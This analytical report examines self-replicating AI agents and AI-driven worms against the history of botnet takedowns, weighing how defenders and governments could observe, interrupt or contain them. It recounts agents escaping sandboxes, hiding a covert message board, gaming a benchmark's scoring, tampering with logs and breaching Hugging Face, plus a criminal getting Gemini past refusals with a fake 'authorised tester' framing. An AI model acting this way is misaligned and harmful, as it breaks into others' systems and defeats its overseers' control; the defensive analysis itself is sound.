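In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, released a worm run by an AI agent into a simulated company network. The network had 33 virtual machines that stood in for servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods for breaking into machines, and Conficker's author had to release a second version to add more. The AI worm examined each machine and devised an attack for it. It used an unmodified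 open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

In fifteen seven-day runs without human help, the worm installed itself on an average of 20.4 of the network's 33 machines (62 per cent) and gained administrator rights on 23.1 (70 per cent). Guan and colleagues report the 23.1 machines as 73.8 per cent of the network, but that percentage matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 flaws the worm had identified.

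Only 44 per cent of attempts to break into a machine worked, and most failures were due to faulty code written by the model. The worm made up for this by retrying, often from several copies. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82 per cent of the time (1 − 0.56³). But after a week the worm had entered only 70 per cent of the machines, so some must have been much harder to break into than the average.

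The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Given published information about them, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. This gives defenders less time to patch, and the time was already too short for Conficker's victims.

Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Copies on the other machines sent their prompts to a model running elsewhere, which allowed the worm to infect simple devices but left those copies dependent on a network connection. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, but this can be true only while at least one machine running the model survives. Conficker's bots, by contrast, kept spreading with no connection to their author because each carried everything it needed to spread.

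The main runs did not test whether the worm could supply its own model. The researchers had 30 GPUs for many simulated networks, so they served all the worm's model requests from a shared pool, which they acknowledge may make the spread look faster than it otherwise would. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up a working model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers had also written tools that handled much of the installation, which helps explain why 88 per cent of successful break-ins led to a new copy.

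The flaws were real, and many had caused trouble in actual networks. But every test machine had at least one flaw and none ran antivirus software or active defences, whereas real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones. The team withheld the worm's code and parts of its method to avoid helping criminals, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

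The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers checked each machine directly for a running copy instead of trusting the worm's logs. They also enforced the isolation from outside the virtual machines so that the worm could not change it.

| Experiment | Where the model ran | What else a copy needed | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | On the cluster the agent already managed | Permission to start new instances | No break-in required |
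| Air and colleagues, May 2026 | On each newly infected server | One or two data-centre GPUs, disk space for the weights, and a route to the next server | Purpose-built servers with one easy flaw and no defences |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | On a shared pool of GPUs; on the infected machine in a separate test | A network connection to a machine running the model | Real flaws, but one or more on every machine and no active defences |

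In October 2026 Anthropic published tests on much weaker hardware, consumer devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (Gupta, 2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the separate steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Such devices are often poorly protected, so an agent that could use them would have far more targets than one that needs data-centre GPUs.

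### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents restored contact with one another after losing it, but they did not copy themselves. The company was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally.

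The agents found they could leave messages for later agents inside OpenAI's systems. They turned this into an unapproved message board, where they exchanged log-in details, attack methods and plans. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, this began more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

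OpenAI's researchers then accidentally wiped the board, which they did not know existed, while dealing with a server outage. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the agents found another way to communicate within two days and coordinated more aggressively than before.

The wipe deleted only the messages. The agents still had the same task and infrastructure, so they could look for another route. Botnets recovered for similar reasons when defenders took the servers but left the operators free, though Srizbi needed two weeks and people to register new domain names. No person had to decide to rebuild the agents' network. But nobody was trying to keep the agents apart, so their recovery does not show how they would have fared against a defender who knew about them.

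The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the period from 7 to 13 July. Noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in that time and about 700 took part in the attack.

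Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent several days trying to make the scoring system accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. That effort led them to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's July report, described agents searching its datasets for the benchmark's answers. METR concluded a month later that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring system worked. METR's explanation is probably better, because its investigators could study the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems.

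IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of the company's servers, and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into the systems of other outside organisations.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, cut it off and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and identified the attackers as its own agents the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that its internal investigation had turned up, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI (2026) made its role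 public on 21 July.

The agents depended on OpenAI throughout. Its computers ran the models, and the company could have stopped every agent by ending the tests. But it was not observing the agents and did not know there was anything to stop, so the victim acted first. The victim could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

The published record has limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood to examine only those seven days, although the behaviour dated back to May. OpenAI also redacted the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. noze adds that 7 per cent of the agent transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Like the Toronto team with its worm, anyone investigating such agents needs evidence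 from the machines themselves.

OpenAI's technical report (2026) stated that the safeguards on its commercial services would have identified the activity as unsafe. This may be true, but it is the company's own assessment, and a copy running on an open-weight model would not have those safeguards.

Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. The July agents are weak evidence about whether that could happen, because they never had to keep themselves running without OpenAI. They do show that many agents can divide up an attack over several days without a human coordinating them.

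### Criminals who use somebody else's model

A Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" used Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that carries out typed requests on a computer, to run a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. The security company Trend Micro obtained more than 200 logs of his sessions, covering 19 March to 21 April 2026. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reports that he typed requests in Russian and Gemini wrote the software, set up the command server and managed the bots. He wrote 11 per cent of the text in the logs.

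In the episode that gives the report its title, firewalls had begun to block the criminal's connections to his bots, so he told the assistant to move the botnet to a new server. The server was running six minutes later, but the bots had not reconnected. The assistant found the fault, and all the bots were back two hours and forty minutes after the start, including the criminal's break. Botnet operators have usually needed days or weeks to recover.

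The whole operation fitted into three text files of about five kilobytes, which a new session could use to rebuild it on another server. Trend Micro's researchers concluded that seizing a server still works but achieves less when the operator can replace it easily. The botnet had only eight computers, however, and the logs do not show whether the method would work with thousands.

Because Gemini is a hosted model, Google could see these requests and refuse them. The refusals were inconsistent. One of the files told the assistant to regard itself as an authorised security tester, which was enough to get its help with the botnet. When the criminal asked for a self-spreading "agent-bomb" that would infect as many machines as possible, the assistant refused, even for a test. He gave up when he could not get around a refusal, but at other times the assistant declined and then suggested how he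 could do the work by hand.

Google could also have closed his account, but this would not have cleaned the clinic's computers, which ran a simple conventional program that checked the command server every five seconds and never contacted Gemini. Without the assistant, he would have had to manage the bots himself or find another model.

A program that consults a model during an attack depends on it more directly. In November 2026 Google reported finding such a program, called exploit_agent, on an exposed server. The program studied newly released patches, used them to create attacks and launched these automatically. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that it was linked to several hosted models and others running locally, so an operator who lost access to one provider could have switched. Google did not name the people responsible. The only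 clue to their identity was a comment in Russian, according to naTemat's *Żywy haker już niepotrzebny. Google ujawnia nowy rodzaj cyberataku AI*.

A program with no AI model of its own can also spread through other people's AI assistants. Guan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which other researchers wrote a message that made AI email assistants pass it on to other assistants. Each copy was only text and needed a victim's assistant to act on it. The companies running such assistants could detect and block the message, much as email providers filter spam.

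Providers can refuse a customer more easily when they know who the customer is. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals took over victims' cloud accounts and used AI models at the victims' expense, sometimes running up bills of more than $100,000 a day. The provider sees these requests as coming from the victim, just as botnet investigators who traced an attack to an address often found another victim.

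### Has it happened outside a test?

No confirmed case of an AI agent copying itself onto other people's machines outside an experiment had become public by late November 2026. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that Anthropic's experiments do not establish that autonomous replication is happening in the real world. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated it as a future development. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, a US cabinet member repeated a suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. The authority's disruption was linked to a router installation, and the two companies blamed a network-capacity problem and a software bug.

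Anthropic expected small models to be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. For such an agent to spread, someone would still have to release it, or it would have to start copying itself unprompted.

A small outbreak could also go unrecognised. Large model downloads and busy GPUs are normal at companies that work with AI, and each copy in the Palisade tests used a different set-up, so defenders would have no fixed pattern to search for. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore good evidence against a large outbreak, which would produce heavy traffic and many victims, but weak evidence against a few copies on rented machines.

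## Which of these abilities could outsiders recover over replicating AI agents?

When defenders cut a botnet off from its operator, the bots receive no new orders. A takedown that only removes the operator would not stop an AI agent that makes its own decisions, because the agent has a goal and a model that works out the next step.

Conficker is the nearest precedent. Its older versions kept scanning for victims after registries had blocked the author's domain names, and in most countries infections peaked almost two years later. But the worm could use only the few ways into a computer that its author had programmed, and eventually it ran out of computers it could enter. An agent that examines each machine and devises its own attack, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, can change its methods without contacting anyone for an update.

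Defenders would therefore need to find something else the agent depends on. Some agents depend on a model that runs on a company's servers, and others on a computer powerful enough to run their own model.

### What takes the place of the command server?

An agent that uses a hosted model has to contact the provider before almost every decision. A Conficker B bot tried to contact its author every two hours, and if it failed, it missed an update and kept running. An agent that loses its provider can't choose its next action, although ordinary programs it has already installed keep running. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) calls this reliance on a provider "a new operational dependency for adversaries". It cites PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, two malware families that Google found requesting commands and code from a model while they ran.

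The provider is also in a stronger legal position than most botnet defenders were, because it owns the servers and can refuse a customer without touching anybody else's computer. The FBI needed a court's permission to answer Coreflood's bots, and ICANN had to waive its fees before registries could block Conficker's domain names cheaply.

A provider can act quickly to cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts, and did not make Fable 5 available worldwide again until 1 July, nineteen days later. The order had nothing to do with replicating agents, but any agent running on those models would have lost access along with the legitimate users. No provider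 would choose such a disruptive response to a few rogue copies. Closing particular accounts is much less disruptive, but the provider first has to work out which accounts to close.

An agent may also be able to use several providers. If it can use five, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of noticing it and closing its accounts in a given week, the chance that all five do so is only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). Conficker's defenders had the same difficulty with 110 top-level domains. The remedy is similar, because providers that warn one another do not each have to discover the agent themselves.

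Some replicating agents would copy only text, namely the instructions and memory files that give them their goals and habits. The new copy would run by sending that text to a hosted model. People in online AI safety debates call such agents personality self-replicators, and they disagree about how hard these would be to stop. Pessimists point out that no single company could stop an agent that can switch providers or fall back on a local model. Optimists reply that only a few companies offer models good enough for long, complicated tasks, so those companies could do a lot by acting together. The optimists are probably right for now, but their case gets weaker as downloadable models improve, and even they expect more trouble once many different kinds of agent are in circulation.

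An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has no equivalent of the command server. Guan and colleagues described their worm as having "no single point of control" that anyone could take offline. Each copy still needs a machine with enough memory, electricity and usually a network connection, and each of these has an owner. The owner of a hacked server can wipe it, a cloud company can shut down a rented machine and an internet provider can disconnect a customer. All can lawfully act on their own equipment, but none knows where the other copies are.

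### The four abilities in both cases

**Observability.** A provider can see more of an agent than any sinkhole could see of a botnet, because a sinkhole records that a machine called in, while a provider receives the text of each request and generates each reply. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered attackers, probably working for the Chinese state, using its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Within about ten days it had banned their accounts and warned the victims. But a provider can still miss what its agents are doing. OpenAI ran every agent that broke into Hugging Face, yet did not trace the break-in to them until four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Outsiders see none of these requests and replies, so they have to rely on what the provider chooses to share.

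If the agent runs its own model, no outside provider receives its requests to the model. Victims may notice the break-in, and network operators may notice unusual traffic. The monitors in San Diego detected Conficker because it tried addresses at random, including thousands that nobody used. An agent that picks its targets has no reason to contact unused addresses, so defenders would have to attract it with decoys. They can learn how an agent behaves from a decoy, but little about how many others exist.

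**Interruptibility.** An agent that relies on a provider's model stops when the provider refuses its requests, until it finds another model. Defenders achieved less against Conficker by blocking domain names. If the agent has its own copy of a model, defenders have to find each machine and deal with it separately. The closest parallel is the slow clean-up of Conficker, one computer at a time.

**Steerability.** Police steered Emotet by putting their own file where the bots collected updates. A provider could in principle do something similar, because an agent acts on the model's replies and one of them could tell it to shut down and remove itself. No provider is publicly known to have done this to a replicating agent. Unlike a refusal, a reply that deleted software on a stranger's computer would raise the same legal questions as Emotet's removal file.

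Conficker checked signatures on its updates, but an agent with its own model does not check signatures on the text it reads. Defenders could therefore leave text on their own systems that is meant to make an intruding agent stop. Once they know which open-weight model an agent uses, they can test the text on an identical copy. But the agent may never come across the text, or may ignore it. Agents also become harder to mislead as developers train them to resist planted instructions to protect ordinary users. Such text is better used as an extra obstacle in defenders' own networks than as a means of commanding a whole population of agents.

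**Attributability.** A provider holds account details, payment records and request history, which lead to the person responsible unless the account belongs to a victim, as it did in the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated. If an agent uses an open-weight model, investigators might identify the model, but that would tell them little because anybody can download it. If nobody intended the agent to copy itself, there may be no operator to find, only whoever had been running it, who might not know that it had escaped.

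| | Botnet with command servers | Agent using a hosted model | Agent running its own open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the point of control | Registries, hosting companies, or police who seize servers | The model's provider | The owner or host of each machine, separately |
| Observability | Good for machines that call in | Good for the provider, poor for everyone else | Fragments, from victims, networks and decoys |
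| Interruptibility | Stops new orders; the malware keeps running | Stops the agent until it finds another model | One machine at a time |
| Steerability | Only if the malware accepts defenders' orders | Possible through the model's replies, but no known case | Unreliable |
| Attributability | Slow, and often only a nickname | Good, unless the account is stolen | Perhaps the model, rarely the person |

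The table is a simplification, because one agent could use a hosted model for difficult steps and a local one for everything else. If defenders cut such an agent off from its provider, it would be less capable but could still run.

### METR's argument about hidden clusters

In 2024, METR made the pessimistic case for the third column. It argued that if rogue agents matched human cybersecurity experts, they could run on many small, hidden GPU clusters, and authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down most of those clusters.

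This argument assumes that the agents have their own copy of the model, because otherwise a provider could cut them off. They must also be expert at both breaking in and staying hidden for months, and have a steady supply of hardware or of money to pay for it. The argument also assumes that governments and companies respond roughly as they do now, with loose checks on who buys or rents GPUs.

METR's own staff disagreed about how much the threat mattered. Some of the wider disagreement comes from confusing the elimination of rogue agents with their containment. A person can believe that nobody could remove every rogue agent, as police have never removed every hacking group, and also believe that governments could keep the agents few and poor by controlling access to GPUs. The more work the agents did to earn money and buy hardware, the more traces they would leave. With their access to GPUs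 restricted, they would struggle to compete with companies that buy GPUs openly.

Later work partly strengthens and partly weakens the argument. In the experiments of 2026, agents installed working copies of open-weight models on servers they had broken into, and some of these models needed only one GPU. An agent could therefore use much smaller clusters, which would be harder to find. The Hugging Face incident showed that hundreds of agents can divide up an attack without a person coordinating them. But the test servers had no defences, and OpenAI's agents never had to hide or pay for their computers.

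The assumption about skill has not been met either, as far as published tests show. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was among the best models at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026, but Anthropic hosted it and gave access only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. The two models that copied themselves in tests were smaller, and the better one succeeded a third of the time against servers with one easy flaw. Agents would come much closer to METR's conditions if somebody stole the weights of a model like Mythos 5 or a company released an equally capable one.

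### Keeping a population small

METR's claim is about finding most of the clusters, but defenders may not have to find most of them at any one time if they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

If each copy produces *b* successors a day and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies a day, the number of copies after *t* days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

Suppose a copy produces a successor every five days and survives for ten, the median detection time that Air and colleagues cited. Then *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, and the population doubles about once a week. If defenders cut the average survival time to four days, *d* rises to 0.25 and the population halves about every two weeks. The defenders can shrink the population without knowing where most of the copies are at any given time, as long as they find each one soon enough.

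This reasoning assumes that all copies are equally easy to find, and they may not be. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 copies survive for four days, that the other 50 are better hidden and survive for thirty, and that successors hide as well as their parents. The total falls to about 830 in the first eight days. After two weeks it is back to nearly 1,000, and more than half of the copies are now the well-hidden kind. A defender who watched only the total would think in the first week that the defense was working. Conficker's slow decline had a milder version of this problem, since the machines still infected after several years were probably the ones nobody maintained.

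Faster removal would not be enough in this example, because the hidden copies multiply unless each one produces fewer than one successor a month. Defenders would also have to slow the agents' spread by patching servers and restricting access to GPUs. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for an agent outside a laboratory.

### Do the agents' advantages hold up?

Agents can adapt to whatever defenders do, but defenders have faced an adaptive opponent before. Conficker's author responded to the working group with two new versions within three weeks. An agent could respond much faster, as OpenAI's agents did when they replaced their lost message board.

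Speed helps an agent much more against defences that rely on recognising it, such as lists of known files or addresses, than against defences that take away something it needs. Conficker's author could not make the registries return his domain names, and he needed weeks of programming to build another channel. An agent can rewrite its code in minutes, but this will not give it a GPU. Rewriting is also risky because the new code may not work. Faulty code caused most of the failed break-ins by the worm that Guan and colleagues tested.

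The need for hardware is therefore the defenders' best advantage, although it may not last. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools governments would need to restrict dangerous AI by how close each is to being usable. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. They rated monitoring inside data centres and tracking shipments of AI chips through manufacturers as ready. They gave their lowest grade to chips that report their own location and to any monitoring of consumer computers.

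These grades fit the present situation fairly well, because large models mostly run in data centres. They fit less well if capable agents can run on home equipment, as Anthropic's tests on smart ovens and television boxes suggest some soon might. Barnett and colleagues hoped to leave consumer computers out of any monitoring scheme, unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous activities needed very little computing power. In either case, governments would have to choose between monitoring ordinary people's computers and accepting that they could not see many of the agents. Barnett and colleagues wanted to avoid this choice by limiting the release of powerful open-weight models, warning that proliferation "could make control of models impossible". Such limits would also restrict researchers and small companies that use the same models, and would do nothing about models people have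 already downloaded.

Differences between copies are a harder problem. Defenders could search for Conficker by the public key that all copies of a version shared, and the FBI removed PlugX with a single command. Agents that write their own attack code and set themselves up differently on each machine share no such feature. Police faced a small version of this problem with Emotet, which ran as three separate botnets with separate keys, and there could be far more varieties of agent.

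If the copies all used the same model, they would still share its very large file, its memory requirements, and its weaknesses, which defenders could study on their own copy. Many lines of copies would probably also die out, because most random changes to a working program make it worse. If only a few survive, however, they are likely to be the ones that defenders' tools do not catch. A single fix would then be worth using against the majority, but defenders would have to expect some copies to survive it.

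Defenders will have AI too. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws planted in software and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of $152 a task. Such tools could close many of the holes a replicating agent needs, but somebody still has to install the repairs. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws attackers were known to be using, while attackers began exploiting newly published flaws within about five days. Conficker infected millions of computers although a patch was already available. Better tools will mainly protect organisations with staff to run them, and a replicating agent will find easy targets among the rest.

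A government might also protect agents. Emotet's main servers were out of reach while they were in Russia, and Bogachev was never arrested there. A country that ignored requests for help could shelter clusters in the same way, whether or not it knew that an agent was running them. This would be riskier than harbouring human criminals, because a replicating agent might also attack the country sheltering it. That risk gives governments a reason to be cautious, but doesn't guarantee that they will be.

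### Who may order a stop?

Perez divides the problem of stopping a system into four questions: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Conficker's defenders had to answer all four during the emergency.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody had. What was missing was mostly legal authority where AI had spread false information or caused economic loss, and mostly the technical means where the system was an agent. The data cover only reported incidents, and most were far less serious than a replicating agent. The result still supports the view that new legal powers would not be enough against an agent with its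 own model, because the people given them would have nothing they could switch off.

No federal law in the United States specifies who may halt an AI system. Perez examined forty governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He proposes a duty to keep a working means of interruption at every point where someone can halt an agent, and an emergency power to order infrastructure-level stops. The duty would help with hosted models, whose providers are easy to identify. The emergency power would matter more for an agent that nobody admits to running, since cloud companies and network operators could carry out the order without knowing whose agent it was. Someone would also have to decide when to restore service, which most existing rules do not cover.

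*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, sorts agents by how many organisations have a say over them. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on common rules, or the agents may operate on the open internet with no central authority. With each step, the available controls depend less on the organisation that deployed the agents and more on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. Conficker's defenders worked in the open environment from the beginning and improvised much of their collective action.

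The framework of Reid and colleagues assumes that an organisation governs at least one agent in any interaction, so it does not describe a population that nobody governs. It is still useful for deciding who can act. When a rogue agent attacks a company, the company governs its own systems even if nobody governs the agent. Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026.

### When nobody knows whose agents they are

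The case for acting without knowing who is responsible is fairly strong for botnets, since registries could block Conficker's domain names without identifying its author. It is weaker when some of the possible responses could start a war.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, used to test this. RAND ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each group played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled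 AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If they blamed rogue AI agents, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They thought they could not pursue these responses together and asked for a way to trace AI agents quickly.

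The players also looked for "no-regret" options, which made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Blocking Conficker's domain names was a similar no-regret measure. The players wanted to be able to shut down particular systems instead of all of them. They did not think the government could do this, and it would require the cooperation of the companies that make and run the systems.

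Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenario had already placed the agents all over the world before the players could respond. The finding about attribution is more informative, because all four groups raised the issue before they learned that AI agents were responsible. It also suggests that traceability matters more for agents than it did for botnets. Nobody proposed a military mobilisation over Conficker, and a wrong guess about its author would have had limited consequences.

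### Measures of last resort

If agents had spread everywhere and threatened human survival, a government might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States could in theory attempt alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, which are closer to what worked against botnets. His pessimism about the global measures is therefore weak evidence about whether local ones would work.

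The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even that might not work, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and a metal-sided one can cut it tenfold. Other countries would have trouble telling the detonations from a nuclear first strike. The pulse would also disable the power and communications that people would need to fight any surviving agents.

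The second is to shut down the internet by interfering with traffic routing, the domain name system or the physical connections. The registries that acted against Conficker withheld domain names that almost nobody else wanted, whereas a global shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the defenders' own communications. Vermeer doubted that a shutdown would be complete, because the internet has so many alternative routes and no single owner. It might slow the spread of agents and make it harder for them to coordinate, but an agent running its own model would keep working on the machine it was already on.

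Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue agents for computers or hunt them down. This would be more selective than his other two options, but no proven tools of this kind exist yet, and he warned that their makers might lose control of them too. Welchia, a worm released in 2003 to remove the Blaster worm, did much of its damage through the traffic it created while looking for computers to repair. A tool that hunted agents across other people's computers would have to search in much the same way. Its makers would also need a way to recall it, which an agent skilled enough to justify the tool might be able to take over.
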